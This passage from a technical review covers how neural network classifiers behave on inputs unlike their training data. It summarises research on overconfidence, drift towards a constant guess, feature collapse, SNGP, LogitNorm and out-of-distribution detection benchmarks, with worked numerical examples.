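| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |

The change did not make the networks less accurate on CIFAR-10. It also worked on images of house numbers, which look nothing like the training noise, but not on CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble those of CIFAR-10. The theorem still applies to these networks. With ACET, the median factor needed for 99.9 per cent confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3, but the networks always reached that confidence.

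### Drift towards the best constant guess

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that a network's outputs often become less confident and closer to the best constant guess as inputs get further from the training data. The best constant guess is the single output that minimises the training loss for a network that ignores its input. For a classifier, it is the frequency of each class in the training set, so with ten equally common classes it gives each a probability of 0.1.

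They trained networks on eight datasets, seven of images and one of text, and tested them on shifted versions, including corrupted photographs, sketches of familiar objects and skin images from other countries. To measure each shift, they trained a simple classifier to tell training inputs from shifted ones, then averaged the probability it gave that each shifted input was shifted. This score is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly. As the score rose, the networks' outputs moved closer to the best constant guess. This held for three loss functions and for both image networks and Transformers.

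Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the score can be high when the new inputs are a narrow subset of the training data, even though the network handles them well. The text result deserves less weight than the others because the researchers kept only the shifted reviews that the network had misclassified. Networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone could move the average output towards the constant guess.

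The drift has a plausible mechanism. Each layer multiplies its input features by a weight matrix and adds constants called biases. After training, the weights are large mainly along the few directions in which the training features vary. Suppose the final layer of a two-class network computes a logit difference of 2φ₁ + 0φ₂. A training input with features (3, 0) gives a difference of 6 and a confidence of 0.998. An input unlike the training data, with features (0.3, 2.9), is about as far from zero, but almost all of its length lies in the direction with zero weight, so its logit difference is 0.6 and its confidence is 0.65.

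In a deep network, this loss can happen at one layer after another until little of the input remains and the biases determine the output. Kang and colleagues found that as they rotated digits or added noise to photographs, the signal in later layers shrank and a smaller share of the features lay in the directions the weights respond to. When they set the features of a late layer to zero, the remaining output was close to the best constant guess. They also found the pattern in a larger ImageNet network, and in smaller networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither.

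A constant guess can still be confident. If a training set has four healthy recordings for every faulty one, the best constant guess is an 80 per cent probability of healthy. A fault monitor that drifts towards this guess on recordings unlike its training data will report them as healthy with about 80 per cent confidence.

Kang and colleagues therefore suggested choosing a training target for which the network's constant guess leads to a safe action. In their example, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4 and abstaining earns 0. A network learns to predict the points for each action. With ten equally common classes, the average for any fixed answer is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, which is worse than the 0 for abstaining, so a network whose predictions have moved to the averages will abstain. The network abstained more often as the images became stranger, and it scored much better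 than an ordinary classifier, but that classifier could not abstain. A fairer comparison would have been with a classifier that abstains below 80 per cent confidence, the break-even point for these rewards.

Outputs did not always move towards the constant guess. Digits altered deliberately to cause errors produced larger features than normal digits, and outputs farther from the guess. When a network estimated age from photographs of faces, its predictions moved towards the guess if the images were blurred but away from it if they contained speckled noise. It predicted higher ages for noisier images, possibly because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

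### Why both results can hold

Hein and colleagues' theorem concerns inputs that grow without limit in a fixed direction. The inputs that Kang and colleagues tested mostly changed direction within a limited range, and their supporting theory assumes inputs of length at most 1.

Suppose a two-class network's logit difference is 2α for an input of length α in a direction common in training, and 0.05α in a foreign direction. At length 10, the differences are 20 and 0.5, so the network's confidence is almost 1 for the familiar input but only 0.62 for the foreign one, which illustrates the drift towards caution. At length 200, the foreign input's logit difference is 10 and the confidence exceeds 0.9999, as the theorem predicts. An unclipped sensor reading might grow 20-fold like this, but a photograph's brightness is limited by its format.

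The measurements by Hein and colleagues fit this account. Their ordinary CIFAR-10 network was less confident on noise, house numbers and CIFAR-100 than on its own test images, but its average confidence on them was still between 0.76 and 0.83, far from the constant guess of 0.1. The images from Nguyen and colleagues are among the exceptions, because the researchers searched for inputs that produce a strong response from the network.

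Developers can use a classifier's lower confidence to detect foreign inputs, as the next section describes. But confidence does not reliably fall after a change of gain, or when a new input happens to contain the features of a known class.

### One layer normalisation

Like the per-sample scaling described earlier, layer normalisation cancels any common factor in an input's features, so the values passed to later layers stop growing as the input moves outward along a ray.

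*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) analyses infinitely wide networks trained until convergence. Such a network's output, averaged over random starting weights, is a weighted sum of similarities between the new input and each training input. The architecture determines the similarity measure, called the neural tangent kernel. Without layer normalisation, similarity can grow with the length of the new input, and the paper proves that some training sets lead to unbounded outputs. One layer normalisation anywhere in a fully connected network puts an upper limit on similarity, so the average output is bounded for every finite training set that meets a standard technical condition.

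They argue that the drift Kang and colleagues found occurs because, with very many input dimensions, the similarity is almost constant for inputs of moderate length. Training inputs with that many dimensions are also nearly perpendicular to one another, which makes the conditions for an unlimited output unlikely.

The guarantee depends on how training selects the weights. Ziomek and colleagues showed that, even with layer normalisation, some weights that fit the training data equally well can produce arbitrarily large outputs. Real networks also differ from the infinite limit because their width is finite. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) points out that the similarity measure in a finite-width network changes during training, so the equivalence with a fixed kernel fails.

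Small real networks nevertheless behaved as the theorem predicts. When trained on three simple curves, networks without layer normalisation continued the trend from the edge of the training data, while those with it levelled off. Ziomek and colleagues also trained networks to predict a structural measure of proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms, then tested them on larger proteins. On the larger proteins, networks with layer normalisation explained 50 per cent of the variance, and those without it explained 31 per cent. Within the training range, the figures were about 60 and 58 per cent.

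A bounded output can still be wrong. If the true relationship is a straight line, a network whose output levels off makes larger errors as inputs move further from the training data, while one without layer normalisation may be right. Ziomek and colleagues do not claim to have solved extrapolation.

The theorem also concerns regression with squared loss, where the labels are finite numbers that a trained network can match exactly. A classifier that separates its training data perfectly can always reduce the usual loss further by enlarging its logits. Even if a similar bound held for logits, it would not necessarily prevent high confidence, because a limit of 10 on the logit difference between two classes still allows a confidence above 99.99 per cent.

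### Feature collapse

Changing only the last layer cannot help if an input unlike the training data receives nearly the same features as a training input. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues call this feature collapse in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021). It arises because training rewards a network for separating its classes but not for preserving other differences between inputs.

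The bearing classifier could have this problem even if it received shaft speed as a second input. When all training recordings are made at 1,800 rpm, speed does not help to distinguish the faults, so the network may learn to ignore it. The inner-race fault at 1,200 rpm then has almost the same features as an outer-race fault at 1,800 rpm, and a detector that measures distances between features will miss it. If the network preserved distances between inputs, the 600 rpm difference would still appear in the features.

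Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) designed a network of this kind, called SNGP, in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*. They first asked what a classifier should output if the correct labels outside the training distribution could be whichever ones make its predictions worst. It should average its learned probabilities with equal probabilities for every class, weighting the learned ones by the chance that the input is in-distribution. This resembles Smyth's calculation with an unknown class, but SNGP must estimate that chance from distances.

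SNGP replaces the final layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training features. For example, with one noise-free training point, the variance at distance d is 1 − exp(−d²), which is 0 at the point itself, 0.63 at distance 1 and 0.98 at distance 2.

To make distances between features meaningful, SNGP also constrains the earlier layers. For two inputs x and x′ with features h(x) and h(x′), it aims for

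L₁ ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ ‖x − x′‖

The lower limit keeps different inputs from being mapped to nearly the same point, and the upper limit keeps tiny input changes from having large effects. Together, the two limits are called a bi-Lipschitz condition. SNGP relies on residual blocks, which output x + g(x), the input plus a learned change. If g multiplies distances by at most c, with c below 1, it can cancel at most a fraction c of the distance between two inputs, so at least 1 − c of it remains. Spectral normalisation enforces the limit on g by scaling down any weight matrix that stretches distances too much.

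The guarantee weakens with depth because these factors multiply. With ten blocks and c = 0.5, L₁ is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, and L₂ is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. So the network could still shrink one distance about a thousandfold while stretching another about 58-fold.

Liu and colleagues tested each half of the method separately. For images, they trained on CIFAR-10 and measured how well the method detected images from outside that dataset, using the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. For text, they trained on requests to 150 services, such as weather queries, and measured the AUROC for detecting requests that fit none of those services.

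| Network | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Out-of-scope requests (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.781 | 0.835 | 0.897 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 0.974 | 0.859 | 0.922 |
| Gaussian process only | 0.976 | 0.887 | 0.941 |
| Both (SNGP) | 0.990 | 0.905 | 0.969 |

An ensemble of ten separately trained networks scored 0.964 on house numbers and 0.888 on CIFAR-100, but took 38 milliseconds per image, compared with 6 for SNGP. SNGP's results are strong for a single network, though Liu and colleagues used an uncertainty score that they had found worked better for distance-aware models. Either half of SNGP alone achieved most of the gain on house numbers, so feature collapse was probably not severe in that test.

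### Deep kernels and the later record

Deep kernel learning also places a Gaussian process on a network's features, and van Amersfoort and colleagues found that its training objective directly encourages collapse. The objective includes a penalty that rises with the determinant of the matrix of similarities between training inputs, so the network can reduce the penalty by making features more alike. For two inputs with similarity k, ignoring noise, the determinant is 1 − k², which falls from 1 to 0.19 as k rises from 0 to 0.9.

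Without constraints, one deep kernel method had an AUROC of 0.498 for telling CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, no better than chance. With residual connections and spectral normalisation, it reached 0.959. A second method improved from 0.876 to 0.958. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the constraints, because the unconstrained versions also used an older architecture and were about two percentage points less accurate. Liu and colleagues tested an unconstrained Gaussian process with residual connections, and it did well on the same pair of datasets, so the architecture may account for much of the difference.

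Van Amersfoort and colleagues also criticised SNGP's approximation. To save computation, SNGP represents similarity by a fixed number of random waves, which makes the final layer a linear model with equally limited weights. As training data accumulate, the uncertainty about all these weights shrinks, and so does the variance everywhere, even where there are no data. In a one-dimensional example, SNGP's uncertainty in a region without data was large after 1,000 training examples, but after a million it was barely distinguishable from the uncertainty inside the training range. Their method, DUE, compares inputs with a small set of learned reference points and did not have this problem. They also extended spectral normalisation to batch normalisation layers, which can stretch distances by a factor of up to about 12.

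Later work has confirmed that these constraints can help, but they still have limits. *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) notes that spectral normalisation preserves distances only in networks with residual layers, and that the main alternative, a penalty on the network's gradients, takes a lot of computation. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still treats feature collapse as a central obstacle for methods that run a single network once. In a test with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, *Distance-informed Neural Processes* (2025) found that several ways of limiting how a network stretches distances improved both calibration and detection, and that setting both an upper and a lower limit worked best.

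SNGP has also done well on medical images. In *Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification In Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Processes* (2026), a version trained on images of white blood cells far outperformed an ordinary network on most of the outside datasets. But *ConflictGuide* (2026) identifies a trade-off that better tuning can balance but not remove. Compressing features helps separate the classes but distorts the distances that SNGP's uncertainty estimates depend on, and preserving those distances limits how much the features can be compressed.

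The bi-Lipschitz condition preserves whatever distance between inputs the developer chooses, and the distance between two pictures' pixel values is often a poor measure of how much their contents differ. Liu and colleagues argue that the condition usually leads a network to preserve meaningful differences instead, but the condition alone does not guarantee this.

Ensembles do not try to preserve distances, but they remain competitive. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) compared uncertainty methods on ImageNet, using photographs of plants and animals and images of textures as foreign inputs. Ensembles and CreRL, which represents uncertainty by a set of probability distributions, were clearly better than an ordinary network at detecting these inputs. EDL and PostNet, which train one network to output its own uncertainty, were among the worst.

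## Detecting single inputs outside the training data, from 2016

A classifier's confidence can help detect inputs unlike its training data even when it is far too high on them, as long as it is higher still on ordinary inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) showed this in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* with a network trained on handwritten digits. The network's average confidence on images of pure noise was 91 per cent, so its confidence could not be taken as the chance of a correct answer. But its confidence on real digits was usually even higher, so ranking the images by confidence separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 0.90.

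Hendrycks and Gimpel distinguished OOD detection from error detection, which means finding inputs that the classifier labels wrongly, but they used the largest softmax probability as the score for both. With a CIFAR-10 network, this score had an AUROC of 0.93 for detecting errors and 0.95 for detecting OOD photographs of scenes. It was worse at detecting OOD inputs that resembled the training data. For a network trained to label parts of speech in *Wall Street Journal* articles, the AUROC was 0.80 on words from tweets but only 0.61 on words from weblogs, whose style is closer to a newspaper's.

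### A score and a threshold

An OOD detector gives each input x a score S(x), which should be higher the more x resembles the training data. The system accepts x if S(x) is at least a threshold λ and raises an alarm otherwise. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2022) follows the common practice of setting λ so that the detector accepts 95 per cent of ordinary inputs. The false positive rate at this threshold, called FPR95, is the percentage of foreign inputs that the detector accepts. If it accepts 60 of 200 foreign images, FPR95 is 30 per cent. FPR95 is 0 for a perfect detector and 95 per cent for one that assigns scores at random.

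A detector can have a good AUROC and a poor FPR95. In Wei and colleagues' tests, using the confidence of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network to detect house numbers gave an AUROC of 0.93, but the threshold that accepted 95 per cent of CIFAR-10 images also accepted half of the house numbers.

Many recent comparisons use a shared set of tests called OpenOOD. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) has four benchmarks, which take their ordinary images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet with 200 classes, and ImageNet with 1,000 classes. Each benchmark also has collections of foreign images, labelled "near" if they resemble the ordinary images and "far" if they don't.

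### Confidence, energy and distance

The table gives four widely used scores. f₁ to f_K are the logits, and h is the vector of features before the final layer. μ_c is the average feature vector of class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how features vary around their class averages.

| Score | Formula for S(x) |
|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | max_k p_k |
| Energy | log(exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K)) |
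| Mahalanobis distance | −min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c) |
| Nearest neighbours | −(distance from h to the k-th nearest training features) |

The energy of an input is the negative of the score in the table, and it keeps information that softmax discards. Logits of (10, 0, 0) give the first class a probability of 0.9999. Subtracting 8 from each logit gives (2, −8, −8) and exactly the same probabilities, but the energy rises from −log(e¹⁰ + 1 + 1), about −10, to −log(e² + e⁻⁸ + e⁻⁸), about −2. If most ordinary inputs have energies near −10, the second input is suspicious, even though the classifier is equally confident about both.

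The usual training loss, −log p_y for the correct class y, depends only on the differences between logits, so it does not directly reward a network for giving ordinary inputs higher logits overall. Whether ordinary inputs get higher logits depends on the network. In *DAVIS*, Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026) tested ImageNet classifiers on five image collections far from the training data. With ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, energy had an average AUROC of 0.87 and confidence 0.74. With Swin-B, a Transformer, confidence did better, at 0.82 compared with 0.62 for energy.

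Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class average, relative to the spread of the training features. If the features have a variance of 100 in one direction and 1 in another, a shift of 10 units adds 10²/100 = 1 to the squared distance in the first direction and 10²/1 = 100 in the second. The nearest-neighbour score requires no assumption about the shape of each class. It resembles the distance check that Kramer proposed in 1992, but uses a deep network's features instead of sensor readings.

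Both distances can only use information that the features retain. An image network typically computes each feature at many positions and then averages the values. If a feature is 10 at one of 49 positions and 0 elsewhere, the average is only 0.2, while the standard deviation is 1.4. Hassan and colleagues added a multiple of the standard deviation to each average. On Swin-B, this reduced the FPR95 of the nearest-neighbour score from 69 to 37 per cent.

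Information can also disappear between a network's early and late layers. *Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) compared layers in several kinds of image network and found that the last layer was usually the best single layer to use. Averaging scores from several layers helped most with CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. For one version of CLIP, a well-chosen combination of layers reduced FPR95 from 46 to 29 per cent. Transformers trained on ordinary class labels gained very little.

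### Training with outliers

Outlier exposure trains the classifier on some foreign inputs as well as ordinary ones. For an ordinary input x with class y and a foreign input x′, the loss is

−log p_y(x) − (α/K) Σ_k log p_k(x′)

The second term, weighted by α, is smallest when the classifier gives all K classes equal probability on x′. Hein and colleagues had used a similar method with noise. Outlier exposure typically uses real images, which are closer to the inputs a detector might receive.

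Training with outliers works best when they resemble the foreign inputs that arrive later. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a CIFAR-10 network with other photographs as outliers. Detection improved on most collections with new classes, but not on handwritten digits. They also tried a related method, adding a separate class for outliers. A network trained this way to distinguish keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as outliers, recognised bottles and cans as foreign but did poorly on hamsters and mice.

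Outlier exposure can also make a classifier less accurate on the known classes. In Li and colleagues' test, it reduced accuracy on shifted images of those classes by more than 10 per cent. The network had learned to assign low confidence to a wide range of unusual images, including some it could otherwise have classified correctly.

Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, trace part of the problem to training for equal probabilities. A school bus belongs to none of the classes of a classifier for cats, dogs and trucks, but it is more like a truck than a cat, and training for equal probabilities erases that relation. Their method instead trains the network towards a softened version of its own prediction for each outlier. Compared with standard outlier exposure, this reduced FPR95 on far images by 9.1 percentage points for CIFAR-100, but by only 2 to 3 points for CIFAR-10 and the 200-class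 ImageNet.

### Normalising the logits

Developers can improve detection without any outliers by changing how the loss treats the size of the logits. Once a network classifies a training example correctly, scaling up the logits reduces the loss without changing the answer. With logits of (2, 0), the correct class has a probability of 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. Doubling the logits raises the probability to 0.98 and cuts the loss to 0.02. Wei and colleagues found that logits kept growing during training, both on images like the training data and on images from outside it.

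Their method, LogitNorm, divides the logits by their length ‖f‖ and a constant τ before computing the loss:

loss = −log [exp(f_y / (τ‖f‖)) / Σ_k exp(f_k / (τ‖f‖))]

The divided logits always have length 1/τ, so the network can reduce the loss only by changing their direction. τ has to be small, because with ten classes and τ = 1 the correct class could never reach a probability above 45 per cent. Wei and colleagues used τ = 0.04 for CIFAR-10.

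After training, the detector uses the ordinary softmax of the logits, without dividing them first. Across six datasets from outside the training data, LogitNorm lowered the average FPR95 from 49.5 to 15.7 per cent for the CIFAR-10 network and from 79.8 to 58.5 per cent for the CIFAR-100 network. The gain varied greatly between datasets, and on one set of scene photographs the CIFAR-100 network's FPR95 fell only from 81.1 to 80.2 per cent.

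Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, found that LogitNorm makes features vary along only a few directions, a form of the feature collapse described earlier. This leaves distance scores with less information. LogitNorm also encouraged features to gather near the origin, where images from outside the training data already tended to lie. Because the final layer is linear, the length of the logits is almost proportional to the length of the features z, so dividing the logits by their own length, as LogitNorm does, is much like dividing them by the length of z.

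The extension divides the logits by the average distance from z to the boundaries between the predicted class m and each other class:

D(z) = 1/(K − 1) × Σ_{i≠m} |(w_m − w_i)·z + b_m − b_i| / ‖w_m − w_i‖

Here w_i and b_i are the final layer's weights and bias for class i. The length ‖z‖ is zero only at the origin, whereas D(z) is zero wherever all these boundaries meet, which is a 503-dimensional space for a network with 512 features and ten classes. Ding and colleagues argue that having this larger set of zeros prevents the features from collapsing to one point, and in their measurements the features varied more evenly across directions.

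The table gives FPR95 in per cent for a network trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes, using the largest softmax probability as the score.

| Training | Near images | Far images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65.7 | 51.5 |
| LogitNorm | 68.6 | 31.3 |
| Extended LogitNorm | 64.5 | 27.7 |

The extension almost halved the misses on far images. It made little difference on near images, where about two-thirds still passed as ordinary.

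### Normalising the features

*Mahalanobis++* (2025) applies a similar idea to an already trained network. It divides each feature vector by its length, so that (6, 8) becomes (0.6, 0.8), and then computes Mahalanobis distances as usual.

Without normalisation, the distance depends strongly on the length of the feature vector, and foreign inputs with short vectors can pass as ordinary. Suppose ordinary vectors have a length of about 20 and a standard deviation of about 2 in some direction. A foreign vector of length 2 pointing in that direction is only one standard deviation out. Dividing each vector by its length reduces the ordinary standard deviation to about 0.1 and puts the foreign vector 1 unit out, or ten standard deviations. Normalised features are also closer to the Gaussian shape that the Mahalanobis formula assumes.

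This discards the length of the features, as per-sample scaling does with sensor readings, so it would hurt detection if ordinary and foreign features differed mainly in length. In image tests it has usually helped. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, found that it beat the original distance in 93 per cent of comparisons on a convolutional network and 61 per cent on a Transformer. It was rarely among the best detectors on small image collections, but on ImageNet it came first more often than any other detector.

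### Rankings that change with the network

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 detection scores on four small and medium-sized image collections. They used a convolutional network trained from scratch by three methods and a Transformer fine-tuned from pre-trained weights. They sorted the foreign collections into near, middle and far groups by their distance from the ordinary images, measured with CLIP. They then used statistical tests to find groups of detectors that performed too similarly to tell apart.

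Scores based on softmax probabilities were best at finding ordinary classification errors on both kinds of network. The best scores for detecting foreign images depended on the network. On the convolutional network, energy and the largest logit did best on foreign images close to the training data, while scores based on distances to class averages, class boundaries or neighbours became stronger as the images grew more foreign. On the Transformer, the best scores were mostly those that measure how much of a feature vector the main directions of the training features leave unexplained.

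Training choices alone can change how detectors rank. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on the same images but in different ways. As Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier summarise the results, no detector was best for every version. The detectors' average AUROC rose with classifier accuracy up to the original training recipe, then fell slightly for recipes that gained further accuracy through strong regularisation, such as training on blends of two images. Making a classifier more accurate can therefore make its detector less effective.

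Some detectors fail on an unfamiliar architecture. In Hassan and colleagues' tests, ASH, which prunes and rescales features before computing the energy, had an AUROC of 0.86 on ConvNeXt-B but 0.17 on Swin-B, far below the 0.5 expected by chance.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to predict which detectors would work well on a network from eight measurements of it, such as how evenly its class averages are spaced. Predictors fitted on one convolutional architecture produced a shortlist of about eight detectors for another. The best detector on the shortlist closed 55 to 80 per cent of the gap between the strongest single fixed choice and the best detector overall. But a random shortlist of the same length also beat the fixed choice, so part of the gain came from having several candidates. Someone without examples from outside the training data would still have to choose among the eight.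 On ImageNet networks, the predicted shortlists did about as well as random ones.

Faults in the test collections make rankings even less certain. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose foreign set contained one of the classifier's own training classes. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.33 to 0.91. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) reports that cleaning 11 existing foreign collections lowered the average FPR95 from 22.6 to 12.2 per cent, so faults in the collections caused almost half of the apparent misses.

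Images close to the training data remain hard to detect even after such corrections. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* takes its foreign images from inside the ImageNet validation set, so they are very similar to the ordinary ones. The lowest FPR95 that any of its 21 detectors achieved with any of its classifiers was 64.4 per cent. The classifier that did best elsewhere, with an average FPR95 of 21.2 per cent, reached only 65.0 per cent on this set. Mahalanobis-type scores were the best or within 2.3 percentage points of the best for every classifier.

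### The invisible gorilla

Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, trained classifiers to recognise malignant skin lesions in images without ink marks, then tested detectors on images with ink. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC was 31.5 per cent higher for red ink, which resembles the lesions, than for black ink. This contradicts the usual assumption that inputs become easier to detect as they look less like the training data. The effect is named after a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white shirts often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit walking through the game.

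Differences between the photographs might have caused this result, so Anthony and colleagues recoloured the colour charts that appear in some skin images and found the same pattern. They also added small squares to chest X-rays. When the classifier had trained on normal X-rays, in which the heart is bright, the detector found bright squares more easily. After they darkened the hearts in the training images, the detector found dark squares more easily.

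Of 40 detectors tested on seven benchmarks, most did worse on marks unlike the region that the classifier relies on. On the real skin images, AUROC fell by an average of 7.1 points for detectors based on internal features and 1.5 points for those based mainly on the classifier's output. This is probably because colour already varies a lot in the training features. Mahalanobis distance divides by that variance, so even a large change of colour adds little to the distance. Removing the five feature directions most sensitive to the colour of the marks narrowed the gap for several detectors. However, Anthony and colleagues needed images with foreign colour charts to choose these directions, and a developer may not have any.

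### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

All of these tests score a detector on whether it recognises where an input came from. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) object that users usually want to know whether the classifier's answer is wrong. Suppose a classifier distinguishes apes from bears and receives a picture of a kind of ape that was not in its training data. Even if it correctly answers "ape", the detector scores better on an OOD test for rejecting the picture. The detector also scores better for accepting a picture of a bear like those in the training data, even when the classifier has mistaken that bear for an ape.

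Li and colleagues argue that a classifier trained only on ordinary classes lacks the right information to detect foreign images, because its confidence reflects uncertainty about which known class is correct. An ordinary photograph of a desk with several objects can be hard to label, while a foreign image can closely match one class. On ImageNet images with more than one reasonable label, confidence-type scores separated ordinary from foreign images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Across 14 networks, such scores averaged an FPR95 above 60 per cent.

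Detectors that measure distances between features have a related problem. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then presented dogs as foreign images. The training task did not require features that distinguish dogs from cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. To find the best result any feature-based detector could achieve, they trained a linear classifier on features from ordinary and foreign images, labelled as such. Even with features from a very large network pre-trained on internet images, this classifier had an error rate above 5 per cent on a difficult collection, and the best practical detectors did considerably worse.

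That extra gap arises because foreign examples are needed to identify which features matter. Choosing the most useful directions for each foreign collection improved the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but directions chosen for one collection made detection worse on others. *MOOD* (2026) found both problems in networks that predict the properties of materials. In some tests, a classifier trained on labelled foreign examples reached an AUROC of 0.7 to 1.0, while detectors without such labels stayed near 0.5 to 0.6. In other tests, neither did better than chance, because the features did not capture the difference between foreign inputs and the training data.

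Detecting foreign inputs is justified when they belong to a new class, because any label the classifier gives them is wrong and accepting one is always an error. Wei and colleagues define the task this way, as finding inputs whose classes may not overlap with the known ones. Such a detector can be useful even if its features are imperfect, since it can catch most of some kinds of foreign input in the collections far from the training data.

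Safety engineers also have a reason to want alarms even when the classifier's answer is right. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) explains that engineers approve an autonomous system for a stated range of conditions, called its operational design domain. If a vehicle enters heavier fog than the designers allowed for, the evidence for its safety no longer applies, even if it has classified every road sign correctly so far. The classifier's training range may be narrower than the approved range, for example because a rare sign appeared in too few training images. A detector that compares inputs with the training data can flag such a sign, which a check on the approved conditions would miss.

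*OpenOOD v1.5* addresses the conflict between detecting shifts and coping with them. Its "full-spectrum" tests require a detector to accept known classes in new conditions while rejecting new classes. This is hard for current methods, which supports Li and colleagues' view that a developer must decide which of the two goals matters.

### Known classes under new conditions

OOD detection and error detection differ most when an operating value changes, because the classifier may still be right. Jaeger and colleagues compared scores by the error rate among accepted inputs, averaged over all possible thresholds. The table gives this rate in per cent for Transformers fine-tuned on each collection. The first three rows contain known classes in new conditions, and the last two add images of new classes, which all count as errors if accepted.

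| Test | Largest softmax probability | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Wild animals, new camera sites | 7.1 | 17.0 |
| Tissue samples, new hospital | 6.3 | 9.5 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted images | 6.9 | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10, with new classes from TinyImageNet | 20.8 | 18.5 |
| House numbers, with CIFAR-10 images | 5.3 | 4.9 |

When only the conditions changed, simple confidence led to fewer errors in every row. Mahalanobis distance was better on the new classes, but by a smaller margin. None of the more elaborate methods in the study beat simple confidence across the full range of shifts. In later comparisons too, softmax-type scores were best at finding ordinary errors.

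Confidence did well partly because Jaeger and colleagues computed it with enough precision. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, a probability rounds to exactly 1 once the largest logit exceeds the others by about 17, so all such inputs get the same confidence. For a Transformer trained on CIFAR-10, this rounding reduced the AUROC for finding errors from 0.95 to 0.86. Storing the logits as 64-bit numbers avoids this drop.

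Detectors sometimes respond to the changes that cause errors. In *MOOD*, they recognised foreign materials better when the network's prediction errors had grown more. But the relation can be weak. Among ink colours in the skin-lesion study, the correlation between the drop in accuracy and the Mahalanobis AUROC was only 0.39. Detectors tended to miss purple and black ink, although purple reduced accuracy by 20 percentage points and black by 9.

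The bearing example is worse than any of these. On a short spectrum, its outer-race and inner-race faults repeat at 108 and 162 Hz respectively in training, but at 72 and 108 Hz at 1,200 rpm. The table applies three scores to the repeat rate, x. The energy column uses the logits −0.1 × (x − 135) and 0.1 × (x − 135), which give the same probabilities as the original logits.

| Recording | Answer | Confidence | Energy | Distance to nearest training input |
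|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either fault, 1,800 rpm | Right | 99.5% | −2.7 | 0 Hz |
| Outer race, 1,200 rpm | Right | above 99.99% | −6.3 | 36 Hz |
| Inner race, 1,200 rpm | Wrong | 99.5% | −2.7 | 0 Hz |

The outer-race fault at the new speed has confidence and energy scores that look more ordinary than those of the training data. The distance score flags this fault, although the classifier classified it correctly. No score based on the repeat rate alone can flag the inner-race fault. Checking whether the shaft speed is within the training range would flag both faults.

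### Rare inputs and false alarms

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when foreign inputs are rare. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is foreign, and a detector catches 95 per cent of foreign inputs while raising false alarms on 5 per cent of ordinary ones. That is an FPR95 of 5 per cent, much better than most results above. Among 100,000 inputs, 100 are foreign, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also raises 4,995 false alarms on the 99,900 ordinary inputs. Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, or about 2 per cent, are real.

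A camera that classifies one image per second would produce more than 4,300 false alarms a day. With an FPR95 of 64.4 per cent, the best result on *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, the detector would catch about 36 of every 100 foreign inputs, and 0.7 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

AUROC and FPR95 do not change with the proportion of foreign inputs, so neither shows this. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which does depend on that proportion. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are foreign, and recall is the share of foreign inputs that the detector flags.

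The share of useful alarms can be even smaller if the operator cares only about errors. Suppose the foreign inputs are known classes in a new condition, the classifier still labels 80 per cent of them correctly, and the detector flags them equally often whether the label is right or wrong. Only 19 of the 5,090 alarms are then for misclassified foreign inputs.

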